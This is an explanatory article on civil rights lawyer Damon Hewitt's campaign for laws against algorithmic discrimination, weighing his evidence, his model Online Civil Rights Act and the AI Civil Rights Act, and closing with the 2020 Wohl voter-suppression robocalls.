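# Damon Hewitt on civil rights protections against algorithmic discrimination

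## Who Damon Hewitt is and why he puts present harms first

Damon T. Hewitt is an American civil rights lawyer and the president and executive director of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a nonprofit legal organization in Washington, D.C. Since 2023 he has been asking Congress to pass a law against algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when an automated system treats a legally protected group unequally or produces unjustified unequal results for it. Banks, landlords, employers, hospitals and public agencies use automated systems, from simple points formulas to machine learning, to help decide who gets a loan, an apartment, an interview or a treatment. Hewitt argues that these systems already deny Black Americans and other people of color equal opportunity, and that this is reason enough to legislate now, whatever AI may do later.

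### Career and organization

Hewitt comes from New Orleans. He studied political science at Louisiana State University and law at the University of Pennsylvania, clerked for a federal appeals judge, and in 2001 received a Skadden fellowship, which pays new lawyers to do public-interest work. He spent more than a decade at the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, where he ran the education practice and set up a New Orleans office after Hurricane Katrina. The Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, in its profile *Damon Hewitt*, credits one of his housing cases with nearly $500 million in new relief for Louisiana homeowners. He also directed a New York state task force on police shootings of off-duty Black and Latino officers whose colleagues mistook them for suspects.

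Hewitt then moved into philanthropy, coordinating grants at the Open Society Foundations after the unrest in Ferguson and Baltimore. He next became the first executive director of the Executives' Alliance for Boys and Men of Color, a network of foundation presidents. He joined the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law in 2019 and became its president in 2021, when Kristen Clarke left for the Justice Department. He signed a letter as president in the committee's *Impact Report 2025* (2026), and its website still listed him in that role in September 2026.

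The Lawyers' Committee dates from 1963, when President Kennedy asked private lawyers to take up civil rights work. In the transcript of a December 2024 Brookings panel, *Why an Equity Lens Is Critical in the Design and Deployment* (2024), Hewitt says the founding meeting took place nine days after the murder of the activist Medgar Evers, with almost 250 lawyers attending. Law firms still lend their attorneys free of charge (more than a million hours in the past decade, by Hewitt's count), and the organization litigates over voting, housing, schools and policing. It also runs a national voter hotline and has a digital justice team of litigators and policy staff that works on technology.

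### The argument

Hewitt (2023) makes his case most fully in *Statement of Damon T. Hewitt*, his testimony on December 13, 2023 to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on competition policy, antitrust and consumer rights. The testimony relies on some terms from discrimination law that need explaining first.

*Disparate treatment* is intentional discrimination based on a protected characteristic, such as race, sex, religion or disability. Federal housing officials charged in 2019 that Facebook gave advertisers a toggle for hiding an ad from men or from women. A landlord who uses that toggle on a rental listing engages in disparate treatment.

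*Disparate impact* is discrimination by effect, in which a neutral rule harms a protected group more than others without adequate justification. Hewitt's example is an online shop that sets prices partly by how far the customer lives from a rival's store. Race isn't part of the rule, but residents of many poor Black neighborhoods pay more because segregation left those neighborhoods with few shops.

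A *proxy* is a data point that stands in for a protected characteristic, as a zip code can stand in for race. Because of proxies, a model can still discriminate after the race or sex column is deleted from its data. Hewitt cites work by Stephanie Kelley and colleagues on a global online lender, where other data predicted an applicant's gender correctly 91 percent of the time. The lender's model overestimated how often women would default, and the problem shrank by a factor of 2.8 when the researchers gave the model the gender data.

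With those terms in hand, the argument from the testimony and the Brookings panel runs as follows.

1. American institutions carry a history of discrimination, from slavery through segregation to redlining (the practice of marking Black neighborhoods as bad risks for home loans).
2. That history shapes the records these institutions keep, so a system that learns from the records tends to reproduce it.
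3. A system that preserves the status quo is therefore not neutral.
4. Automation speeds decisions up and removes the people who might have caught a mistake.
5. The harm is already occurring.
6. So lawmakers should act now.

Few people will dispute Hewitt's history. He calls redlining the analog version of a discriminatory algorithm, which is fair because officials put racial geography into a formula for home-buying subsidies that a clerk could then apply without any ill will. His account of how past discrimination affects modern systems is also fairly standard. Software that searches for correlations uses the long-term effects of discrimination as predictors, and its users then mistake those effects for facts about a person's character or preferences.

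The step about neutrality is more open to dispute. Suppose a lender's model predicts repayment equally well for everyone, and Black applicants do worse because on average they have less wealth to fall back on. (*Questions from Senator Thom Tillis for Damon Hewitt* (Hewitt, 2023), his written answers after the hearing, gives median household wealth as about $44,900 for Black families and $285,000 for white families.) The lender will say that it measured a gap it did not create. Hewitt's answer at Brookings was that anything that merely maintains the status quo is "inherently tinged with some bad," and that he does not want to settle for it. Disparate impact law requires the lender to justify the model, but lets the lender keep it if the justification is good enough.

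One of Hewitt's health-care examples involves a plain error that people can want fixed without sharing his view of neutrality. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used algorithm for finding patients with high medical needs. Its designers had it predict cost instead of sickness, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them at the same level of illness, and the algorithm underestimated how sick they were.

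Hewitt also argues that automation makes existing harms worse. He told the Brookings audience that faster decisions on bad data deprive people of "touch points," moments when a human being might notice what a form leaves out. He mentioned California teachers who use AI to grade essays, a practice that may leave no room for partial credit. But a study of mortgage prices by Robert Bartlett and colleagues complicates his argument. At fintech lenders (companies that lend mainly through software), Black and Latino borrowers paid 5.3 basis points more than equivalent borrowers on purchase loans and 2.0 more on refinancing. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so the larger gap is about $160 a year on a $300,000 loan. The study also found that fintech lenders discriminated less than lenders who met their customers face to face. Hewitt reports this finding in the appendix to his testimony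 but not in the body.

Human discretion, whose loss Hewitt regrets, also allows discrimination. What remains of his point is that a faulty formula can harm more people than one prejudiced loan officer, because it can affect applicants at every lender that adopts it.

### How good is the evidence that the harm is here?

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law says on its page *AI Civil Rights Act*, which promotes a bill now before Congress, that mortgage algorithms denied Black applicants up to 80 percent more often than white applicants with similar profiles. This figure turns up more than any other. Hewitt gave it to the Senate twice, attributing the denials to mortgage approval algorithms in the body of his testimony and to lenders in the appendix.

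Both versions go back to an August 2021 investigation by Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner for The Markup, a technology news outlet. Using records that lenders file with the federal government, they reviewed more than two million applications for conventional mortgages, which the government doesn't insure. They used statistical controls to compare applicants who were similar in factors such as income and debt. Nationally, lenders were 40 percent more likely to turn down Latino applicants than similar white applicants. The figure was 50 percent for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, 70 percent for Native Americans and 80 percent for Black applicants.

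It helps to be clear about what kind of number this is. If lenders turned away 10 of every 100 white applicants, they would turn away 18 of every 100 similar Black applicants. That is a large gap. (The "up to" on the website is odd, since 80 percent was the national figure for Black applicants and not the top of a range.)

The appendix's wording is better because the investigation measured lenders' decisions. Software played a part, since lenders were using formulas required by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy many American mortgages. But a denial in the records could have come from the formula, a loan officer, or a stricter rule of the bank's own, and the public files do not include the software's recommendation. To show that the algorithm itself discriminated, a researcher would need that recommendation for each applicant.

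The public files also leave out credit scores, which lenders weigh heavily. If Black applicants had lower scores on average, that explains some of the 80 percent, but the data don't show how much. Hewitt can reasonably reply that credit scores reflect the same history he objects to, and his appendix cites research showing that credit-scoring data can predict an applicant's race. But this is a disparate impact argument, and making it means conceding that the applicants may have differed on paper. Most people who read "similar profiles" will assume that the applicants had similar credit scores. Hewitt could defend the narrower claim that lenders rejected Black applicants far more often than white applicants who looked similar to them in the public data.

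Hewitt also writes in his testimony that in 2020 Wells Fargo's algorithms discriminated in mortgage refinancing, rejecting over half of Black applicants and approving over 70 percent of white ones. He gives raw rates, with no adjustment for income, debt or credit, so they don't show discrimination on their own. In Los Angeles, local agencies used a survey-based score to rank homeless people for subsidized housing. In 2021, among those under 25, 67 percent of white people got top priority, compared with 56 percent of Latino and 46 percent of Black people. These are also raw rates, but they are stronger evidence in one respect, because the disparity is in the score itself and there is less doubt about whether a human or a formula was responsible.

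Some entries in the appendix are not examples of algorithmic discrimination. One is the finding that Airbnb hosts turned away guests with distinctively Black names. The hosts themselves made that choice, though the website gave them the opportunity. The appendix also lists data breaches at credit bureaus and the effects of Instagram on teenage girls, which are real problems of a different kind.

I think most readers will agree that the remaining evidence is enough to support the claim that automated systems have treated people of color worse in several parts of American life.

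The evidence is not enough to support Hewitt's statement that algorithmic discrimination is denying "millions of Americans" equal opportunity, and the testimony gives no count. The two million figure in the mortgage investigation is the number of applications reviewed, and by any account most of those applicants suffered no discrimination.

Hewitt also argues that if existing civil rights laws and agency resources were sufficient, the problem would not be pervasive. That conclusion is hasty, since theft is pervasive even though it is clearly illegal. Widespread algorithmic discrimination could mean that the law has a gap or that too few people enforce it, and the two call for different remedies. At the Brookings event, the moderator, Nicol Turner Lee, described a housing-voucher holder's suit against SafeRent Solutions, a tenant-screening company that had just settled for $2.2 million. Existing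 law can evidently reach some of these systems. Hewitt's better point is that most people never learn that an algorithm scored them, so they will not sue over it.

### Present harms and speculative ones

Hewitt has addressed existential risk from AI directly but briefly. In the conclusion of his testimony, he wrote that people often describe the threats of AI as science fiction, while algorithmic tools already harm communities of color every day. He then quoted Vice President Kamala Harris, who had spoken the month before of "additional threats that also demand our action."

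As the words "additional" and "also" suggest, Hewitt does not deny in the testimony that AI could cause a catastrophe, or tell Congress to ignore the possibility. He appears to rank it lower, judging by his six principles for legislation. They deal with discrimination, testing, product safety, transparency, personal data and enforcement, and none mentions people losing control of an AI system. His concerns do extend beyond civil rights. April Ryan (2025) quoted him as naming the threat that unregulated AI poses to both civil rights and national security as a top priority.

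A serious objection to putting present harms first is that a harm's urgency depends on its severity and permanence as well as its certainty. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that AI kills everyone would mean an expected loss of about eight million lives. Extinction also can't be remedied, whereas a court can order a bank to compensate a family for a mortgage it wrongly refused. If the danger comes from systems that companies are building now, it will be too late to act once the harm is proven.

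Hewitt's side can answer some of this. Investigators can document a refused loan, while the probabilities are guesses. Present harms are also less reversible than the mortgage example suggests. Hewitt attributes a century of damage to redlining, including shorter lives, and no settlement can restore those years. But even a century of damage leaves people alive to repair it, so anyone who takes the one-in-a-thousand figure seriously will still want a good deal of attention on the larger risk.

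Congress may not have to choose between addressing present harms and future risks. Testing systems before release and holding their makers liable for damage would help with both. Hewitt's proposals include a duty of care and a ban on "abnormally dangerous activities," and in his written answers he described his organization's model bill as broad enough to cover generative AI and later technology. A government that has auditors, a regulator and a practice of requiring evidence before release is better prepared for either problem.

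The overlap is limited. An audit of whether a lending model treats Black and white applicants alike does not test whether another model can evade its operators. Liability requires survivors who can sue and a company with enough money to pay them, and in the worst cases there may be neither.

### The Homeland Security board and Radsch's objection

In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security created an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise it on AI in critical infrastructure. Hewitt, who puts present harms first, served on it with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Altman and Amodei had both signed a 2023 statement ranking extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

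*DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as 'Part and Parcel'*, a GovCIO Media article, reported that after the board's first meeting Alejandro Mayorkas, then the Homeland Security secretary, said members had told him that the civil rights implications of AI were "part and parcel of safety." The statement was friendly but committed nobody to very much. Hewitt was less enthusiastic at Brookings. He said that technology and corporate executives dominated the board, and that he had gone there to influence the result and reduce the harm of whatever would otherwise come through. He did not name a change that he or the other civil rights members had won. When a man in the audience remarked that people who sit down in a restaurant expect to eat, Hewitt agreed that having a seat at the table was not enough.

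Hewitt calls his whole approach "harm reduction." He explained that lawyers who fight structural racism know they will not end it in their lifetimes, so they work for better laws and enforce the ones they have. *Damon Hewitt Evaluates Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, from Skadden Fellowships, reproduces a November 2023 comment in which he said AI could help advance opportunity for Black and Brown people if guardrails came first.

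Courtney Radsch, who directs the Center for Journalism and Liberty and sat on the same panel, thought this conceded too much. She said that harm reduction starts with the systems already in place. A few very rich companies control the computing power, data and talent, she argued, and use their profits to influence regulation, leaving everyone else to deal with damage they had no say in. She had earlier made a related point that training facial recognition on more Black and Brown faces might make it fairer but would also make it better at surveillance. Hewitt said he agreed with that completely, and later added that some uses of AI should be off limits.

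Hewitt answered the charge about power by arguing for regulation. He told the audience that the toaster that made their breakfast is more regulated than AI, and that if it burns their house down, somebody is going to pay. This is a loose description of the law, because fair housing law already applies to algorithms, and Meta settled a federal suit under it over housing ads. But his case for regulation is stronger than the comparison suggests. A kitchen fire is hard to miss, while an applicant may never learn that a hidden score ruled them out, so waiting for victims to complain works worse for algorithms than for toasters. That is a reason to test algorithms before anyone uses them. Hewitt added that his organization's model bill would also limit what data companies may collect, which goes partway toward the earlier intervention Radsch wanted.

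Hewitt shares a good part of Radsch's diagnosis, but the law he is campaigning for would regulate what large platforms do without restricting their size or ownership. After the 2023 hearing, Senator Thom Tillis asked him about the AMERICA Act, a bill to stop large digital advertising companies from owning more than one part of the ad market. Hewitt answered that the Lawyers' Committee had taken no position, but he said that large platforms can use data to lock in market power at the expense of Black and Brown entrepreneurs, and that Congress should address it.

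## The model law: civil rights, product safety and privacy rules for algorithms

Hewitt recommends to Congress a law that began as a thirty-page draft, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Online Civil Rights Act* (2023). His staff adapted it from a stalled federal privacy bill and borrowed from other proposals in Congress, California and Washington, D.C. The draft has provisions for each of the six principles in his testimony. The Lawyers' Committee launched it in December 2023, with endorsers including the NAACP and the National Urban League. Hewitt said at the time that legislators could adopt it "in whole, or at least in part."

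The bill covers algorithms that affect decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care, schooling, policing, voting and similar matters. It puts separate duties on the *developer*, which builds a system, and the *deployer*, which uses it on people. It applies only to machine learning, techniques of similar complexity, and formulas derived from them. The bill probably wouldn't cover a points formula that officials wrote by hand, and the Los Angeles housing score that Hewitt cites as evidence may be such a formula.

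### The ban on discrimination

Section 101 makes it illegal to offer, license or use an algorithm that discriminates based on a protected characteristic, including through disparate impact. The protected characteristics include income level and limited English proficiency, which most federal civil rights laws do not list. Age is not included, although federal law already forbids age discrimination in employment.

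An invented example shows how the ban would work. An employer runs 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants through a résumé screener sold by a software company. The screener passes 600 of the white applicants (60 percent) and 420 of the Black applicants (42 percent). The ratio of the Black pass rate to the white pass rate is 0.70.

Employment lawyers would compare that ratio with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978. Agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence that a hiring test harms a group. An employer can still justify a test that falls below 0.80, and meeting the threshold doesn't guarantee a win in court.

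The rule's future is in doubt. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reported that in June the Justice Department rejected the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) disparate impact guidelines because they create liability for effects alone. By October, the commission had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, apparently the ones that contain the rule, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Workers can still bring disparate impact claims in court under Title VII, the 1964 employment law, which neither step repeals.

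The model bill sets no numerical threshold, for the good reason that ratios are misleading in small groups. If ten people of each race applied and the screener passed six white and four Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.67, but one more Black applicant passing would raise it to 0.83. But without a threshold, a company can't know in advance how large a gap the law allows.

The bill uses a test of justification instead of a threshold. Once a rejected applicant shows the gap, the employer must prove that the screener is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest, such as finding people who can do the job. If the employer proves that, the applicant can still win by showing that an alternative would serve the same interest with a smaller gap. Suppose the screener gives points for living near the office. If it passes 58 percent of white and 52 percent of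 Black applicants without those points, and the people hired perform just as well, the employer would lose. The applicant doesn't have to identify the input that caused the gap, because the bill treats the algorithm as a single practice unless the company proves that its parts are separable.

Some gaps can't be fixed so easily. Suppose that 80 percent of the applicants who pass an employer's screener would do well in the job, whether they are white (480 of 600) or Black (336 of 420). Applicants who pass are then equally likely to succeed in both groups, which is one reasonable idea of fairness. Another is equal pass rates, but to reach them the employer would have to pass 180 more Black applicants with lower scores. If half of those would do well, the success rate among Black applicants who passed would fall to 71 percent. The employer can't satisfy both ideas of fairness with this screener.

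The bill doesn't choose between these measures. Auditors must report effects on each group and explain their method, and a court decides whether the company has justified the result. This approach is sensible for a law that covers both mortgages and school admissions, but it gives companies little guidance. The employer also couldn't safely set a lower passing score for Black applicants, since that would be disparate treatment. The bill's exceptions cover self-testing and efforts to widen the pool of applicants, not decisions about whom to hire.

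For hiring, the bill's ban on discrimination adds little because Title VII already uses much the same test, so an employer might object that a new law is unnecessary. But the rest of the bill puts duties directly on the developer, requires testing in advance and allows money damages that Title VII reserves for intentional discrimination. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law answers the objection with Hewitt's point about hidden scores, which supports testing and notice but doesn't show that the old definition of discrimination was inadequate.

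### Audits before and after release

Under section 102, the developer of the screener must first consider whether harm is plausible. The bill defines harm as any non-trivial adverse effect, which surely includes losing a chance at a job. The developer must therefore hire an independent auditor before putting the product on the market. The auditor examines the design, the training data, the results for different groups and the developer's efforts to find a less discriminatory version. The developer has 30 days to send the evaluation to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, and to publish a summary without trade secrets.

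The employer must commission its own evaluation before using the screener. Each year it must check for harm again, commission a new outside audit if harm is plausible, and send the developer a summary. The developer reviews the summaries from all its customers and may notice a problem that no single employer could see.

If the first audit finds the 0.70 ratio, section 102 does not automatically take the screener off the market, but the developer can no longer say it didn't know. The summary sheet accompanying the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Online Civil Rights Act* calls the audits a "paper trail for enforcement," and a rejected applicant's lawyer would want that record.

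The first step is the weak point because the company itself decides whether harm is plausible. If it decides that harm is not plausible, it only has to keep that finding in its own files for five years. It also chooses its auditor.

The burden on small businesses is harder to defend. The bill doesn't exempt them, so a ten-person firm that buys a screening tool would need an auditor before using it and probably every year afterward. Congress.wiki's summary of the later bill in Congress (2025) lists legal costs that companies may pass on to consumers and definitions broad enough to leave companies uncertain for years. The Lawyers' Committee answers that civil rights laws didn't kill the housing or job markets. Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights said innovation is not harmful at a December 2025 press conference with Hewitt (GBH, *Markey reintroduces legislation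 to combat bias in artificial intelligence*, 2025).

These replies address the claim that regulation kills innovation, but they don't justify making a thousand small employers each pay to audit the same product. Applicants differ from place to place, so a screener can be fair at one firm and unfair at another. Even so, one thorough audit of the developer, with a simpler check by each small employer, would probably catch most of the problems for much less money.

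### Safe, effective and open to appeal

The duty of care in section 201 makes it illegal to offer or use an algorithm that is not "safe and effective." The duty reflects the product-safety idea behind Hewitt's toaster comparison, and it protects people of every race.

An algorithm is *effective* if the company has taken reasonable steps to ensure that it performs at a level a specialist would consider reasonable, works as advertised, and uses data suited to the task. A developer who advertises that the screener finds the best salespeople would need some basis for the claim.

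The definition of *safe* is more demanding. The company must take reasonable measures against the harms its audits identify, and the intended use must be unlikely to violate the act. The company must also consider withdrawing the product and reasonably conclude that all of the following are true:

- Substantial harm to individuals is unlikely.
- The benefits to the people affected likely outweigh the costs to those people.
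- People can reasonably avoid the algorithm.
- Deceptive practices are unlikely.

Read literally, this could outlaw many ordinary hiring tools, including unbiased ones. A person who needs work can't easily avoid an employer's screener, and the employer's savings don't count as a benefit to the people affected. The drafters seem to have started from the FTC's test for unfair practices, under which a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury, people can't reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits don't outweigh it. A company wins under that test if it defeats any one of those points, but under the model bill it would have to satisfy every condition.

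Letting applicants choose a human reviewer could meet the condition about avoidance, but section 204 gives the FTC two years to write rules on when people may opt out of an algorithm or appeal its decision to a human. Until it does, the rejected applicant would have neither option under the bill. A company could also charge people more for opting out, or refuse to serve them, if the difference is necessary and directly related to the value the algorithm provides.

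The applicant would have a clearer right to information. Section 401 requires a notice of at most 500 words when a person first encounters the algorithm. After the rejection, section 402 entitles the applicant to a free explanation of the screener's result, including at least the three most significant factors. If one of them is a long commute, the applicant has something to investigate. The explanation must also be "truthful, accurate, and scientifically valid," a standard that is fairly easy to meet for a points system but can be very difficult for a large neural network. Because the explanation covers only one person, the applicant would need the audit summary to learn that Black applicants were failing more often.

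### Personal data and "privacy rights are civil rights"

Section 301 imposes data minimization. A deployer may use personal data only as needed to provide what the person requested, or for one of 15 listed purposes, such as security and fraud prevention. To train an algorithm on personal data, a developer needs each person's express consent for that specific algorithm.

Consent is hard to obtain from millions of people, and a developer can't easily remove someone's data from a finished model. Requiring consent could also work against the rest of the bill. If Black applicants distrust the developer and refuse consent more often, the screener will be trained on less data about them and may assess them less accurately.

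The bill's exemptions reduce this problem but also weaken the protection. Its definition of personal data leaves out job applications that an employer uses only for hiring, so the employer could screen résumés without triggering these rules. Giving the same résumés to the developer to train a new product would probably require consent. The definition also leaves out "publicly available information," which seems to allow developers to copy public web pages without asking. A year after the launch, Alex Ault, a policy counsel at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, complained about companies scraping people's data to build tools that work against them, but the model bill would permit much of that scraping.

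The Lawyers' Committee defends these rules by arguing that data a company never collects can't leak or feed a discriminatory system, and that people now sign away their data in long privacy policies. Hewitt went further in a 2022 interview, CEPA's *Data Privacy Reform Must Consider Civil Rights*, saying that "privacy rights are civil rights." He was speaking of people of color under surveillance by the state and by white supremacists, and of crime-prediction software that overestimates how dangerous Black and Latino people are.

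This is persuasive as a claim about causes. A company needs information about people in order to sort them, and surveillance has often fallen on those with the least power to object. But privacy and equality are different. A mortgage lender that collects only what it needs will still know the address of the house, which can be a proxy for race. An auditor looking for discrimination needs to know, or at least estimate, people's race, which means more sensitive data. The drafters saw this second problem and made audits one of the 15 permitted purposes.

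The slogan predates Hewitt's presidency. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Privacy Legislation and Regulation* page lists a March 2019 article by Gaurav Laroia and David Brody with the slogan as its title. That month, Free Press (2019), a media advocacy group, announced a model privacy bill it had written with the Lawyers' Committee, then led by Kristen Clarke. The bill would have stopped companies from using personal data to discriminate in jobs, housing, lending and voting.

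Congress came closest to this idea with the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022, which combined limits on data with a ban on discriminatory uses. Hewitt recommended it to the White House, and Brody repeated the slogan when the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law endorsed the bill. A House committee approved it 53 to 2, but it never became law. The Lawyers' Committee used its text as the starting point for the 2023 model law.

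In 2024 Congress tried again with the American Privacy Rights Act. Biometric Update's *Opposition to U.S. federal privacy law grows louder* reported that the June draft had dropped a section called "Civil Rights and Algorithms," while advertisers complained that the remaining limits on data were too strict. In *Lawyers' Committee Opposes New Draft of American Privacy Rights Act*, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law called a privacy law without protection from discrimination "a house with no foundation." It urged representatives to vote against advancing the bill unless they restored the civil rights provisions and closed privacy loopholes.

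That position was a sacrifice for a group that considers a comprehensive privacy law a major public good, and the country still has no such law. But the Lawyers' Committee also objected that the draft exempted data on a person's own device and was weaker than the state laws it would have displaced.

### Enforcement and Section 230

The FTC, state officials and individuals could all enforce the model bill. A state could seek $15,000 per violation or 4 percent of the company's average annual revenue, whichever is greater. After notifying the FTC and the state attorney general, who would have 60 days to decide whether to join, the rejected applicant could sue for triple damages or $15,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus punitive damages and legal fees. A clause in the job application requiring private arbitration or forbidding a class action would have no force.

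The screener rejected 580 Black applicants, so at $15,000 each the employer could owe $8.7 million for one round of hiring. Only 180 more would have passed if Black applicants had passed at the same rate as white applicants, but nobody can say which 180. Large penalties make some sense when most victims never discover the harm, because a company that rarely gets caught has little to fear from small penalties. It is less clear why the same minimum should be available for a defective notice.

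Private suits matter more now than they did in 2023. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reported in August 2026 that the FTC would no longer bring disparate-impact cases, arguing that they exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race. A new statute could give the commission that authority but couldn't make its leaders want to use it, and opponents would raise the same objection about race in court.

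Section 504 of the model bill deals with *Section 230*, a 1996 law that generally stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what other people post there. If a user libels someone on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but usually not Facebook. The model bill would deny this immunity for material that a company creates, even partly, with generative AI. Miller (2024), in *Imagining the Possibilities for an Online Civil Rights Act*, notes that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed the same thing. Hewitt told CEPA that he already reads the law narrowly, as protecting platforms from liability for what third parties do but not for their own choices about what to amplify. If he is right, a chatbot's answer is the company's own product and section 504 would mostly settle a dispute about what the law already means, though it would not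 affect the résumé screener either way.

### The AI Civil Rights Act

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, first introduced the AI Civil Rights Act in September 2024. The bill didn't get out of committee before that Congress ended (Government Executive, 2025). In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force published a report on AI that discussed discrimination, among other harms. Hewitt, who had taken part in one of the task force's panels, responded that both chambers had now analyzed the issue and that Congress should pass legislation like Markey's bill.

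Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York reintroduced the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act on December 2, 2025. Hewitt says it adopts most components of the model bill. The House text, in AGORA's *HR 6356 Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), does include most of them, but with large changes.

| Subject | Online Civil Rights Act | AI Civil Rights Act of 2025 |
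|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Bans disparate impact, with no numerical threshold | Same, with age, immigration status, veteran status and other traits added |
| Harm that triggers an audit | Any adverse effect that is more than trivial | An adverse effect that involves a protected characteristic, force or coercion, or a constitutional right |
| Company finds no plausible harm | Keeps the finding on file | Must send the finding to the FTC |
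| Duty of care | "Safe and effective," with a ban on abnormally dangerous activities | Similar standards, without that ban or the condition that people can avoid the algorithm |
| Human alternative and appeal | FTC writes rules within two years | Same |
| Personal data | Data minimization and consent for training | Disclosure only |
| Explanations | A right on request | An FTC study of whether the right is feasible |
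| Generative AI | Labels on commercial content, no Section 230 immunity | Neither |
| Enforcement | FTC, states and individuals | Same, with FTC authority over banks and nonprofits added |

Some of these changes are improvements. The FTC normally has no power over banks, and the model bill didn't give it any, a surprising gap given how often Hewitt talks about mortgages. The new definition of harm would also spare many companies an audit. But a screener that rejected good applicants of every race at random would no longer need an audit, so the bill has moved away from general product safety. The yearly outside audit is also weaker, because it happens only if the employer's own review finds that harm occurred.

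The largest loss is the section on personal data. Hewitt's organization now champions a civil rights bill that omits most of the privacy protections, though in 2024 it opposed a privacy bill because the civil rights protections had been removed. These positions are compatible if Congress passes a separate privacy law. Without one, the civil rights bill would give the rejected applicant a notice and the benefit of an audit, but no right to an explanation and little control over what a developer does with a résumé.

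The bill has no Republican sponsors. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) lists Markey and four other Democratic senators: Cory Booker, Jeff Merkley, Elizabeth Warren and Mazie Hirono. Clarke's House version has 21 Democratic cosponsors. In September 2026, LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025) page still showed the Senate bill in the Commerce Committee, with no action since the day Markey introduced it. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it a third time.

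## AI, disinformation and voter suppression

On November 8, 2023, five weeks before he testified to the Judiciary subcommittee, Hewitt gave senators a different reason to regulate AI, arguing that it will make it easier to keep Black people from voting. He was contributing to the fifth AI Insight Forum, on elections and democracy. The forum was one of nine private meetings that Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held that fall with Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. The senators wanted advice before Congress wrote laws on AI, and more than 150 experts took part, according to *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024).

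Hewitt (2023), in *Written Statement of Damon T. Hewitt*, told the senators that people already spread lies online to keep Black voters at home, and that AI would let them do it faster and more convincingly. He noted that Russia had tried to depress Black turnout in 2016 with fake accounts and ordinary online ads, and wrote that AI could give the same kind of influence to "virtually anyone with a laptop." He wanted AI companies to stop their products from generating misinformation before the 2024 election, and platforms to keep out people with a record of deliberately misleading the public. These requests were in addition to the civil rights and product-safety rules he would soon take to the subcommittee.

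### Falsehoods, threats and persuasion

Hewitt's statement covers several kinds of message that the law treats differently. One recorded phone call might falsely say that a power cut has closed the polling place and that the election will take place tomorrow (Hewitt's own example). Another might warn that the police will use voting records to find people with old warrants, and a third might say that a candidate will raise taxes.

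The call about the power cut is false information about how to vote. It works if people believe it and miss the election, so a researcher measuring the damage would have to find out how many stayed home. Governments have some room to punish lies like this, because anyone can check the facts and the lie concerns election procedure, not a political opinion.

The call about the police is voter intimidation. Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 makes it illegal to intimidate, threaten or coerce anyone for voting, or to attempt to do so. Courts consider how a reasonable listener would take the message, and a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that it kept anyone from voting.

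The call about taxes is persuasion, which the First Amendment protects strongly even when it is unfair. Researchers can measure its effect by comparing the opinions of people who heard the call with those of people who didn't.

These categories overlap. A threat may be based on a lie, and a fake video of a candidate is a lie meant to persuade. But evidence about one kind of message is often of little use in understanding another.

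### The 2020 robocalls

Hewitt's main evidence was *National Coalition on Black Civic Participation v. Wohl*, a lawsuit his organization had mostly won by the time of the forum. Judge Victor Marrero set out the facts in his March 2023 ruling, which is available on FindLaw. In 2019 Jacob Wohl, a political operative, drafted a fundraising prospectus for a group that would discourage Democratic voters, including Black voters, from voting. The following summer he and Jack Burkman, a Washington lobbyist, tried something similar by robocall, an automated call that plays a recording.

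Wohl found a Black voice actress through Craigslist and paid her between $250 and $300. Burkman sent $1,000 to a dialing company, Message Communications, which called 85,307 numbers on August 26, 2020. The actress introduced herself as Tamika Taylor of Project 1599, supposedly a civil rights organization. She said that if people voted by mail, the police would use their information to track down old warrants and credit card companies would use it to collect debts. She added that the Centers for Disease Control wanted the records to find people and make them get vaccinated. She warned listeners not to be "finessed" into giving their details to "the man."

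The targeting was crude. Wohl emailed Burkman a list of seven cities whose "black neighborhoods" they should call, and Burkman replied with his own list. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2023), which regulates phone networks, found that they had told their dialing companies which zip codes to use. A few hours after the calls went out, Burkman wrote happily that he was "getting angry black call backs." Recipients could call him back because the caller ID showed his name and number.

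Voters complained to the Lawyers' Committee's hotline. In October the Committee sued on behalf of eight voters and the National Coalition on Black Civic Participation, a nonprofit that works to raise Black turnout. On October 28 Marrero ordered the men to stop and to call everyone back with a correction, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Enjoining False Robocalls About Voting by Mail* (2023). He described their conduct as electoral terror. But by then nine weeks had passed since the calls, and the election was six days away. Two days later he still could not tell whether the men had complied. This timing supports Hewitt's complaint that remedies after the fact are "woefully insufficient."

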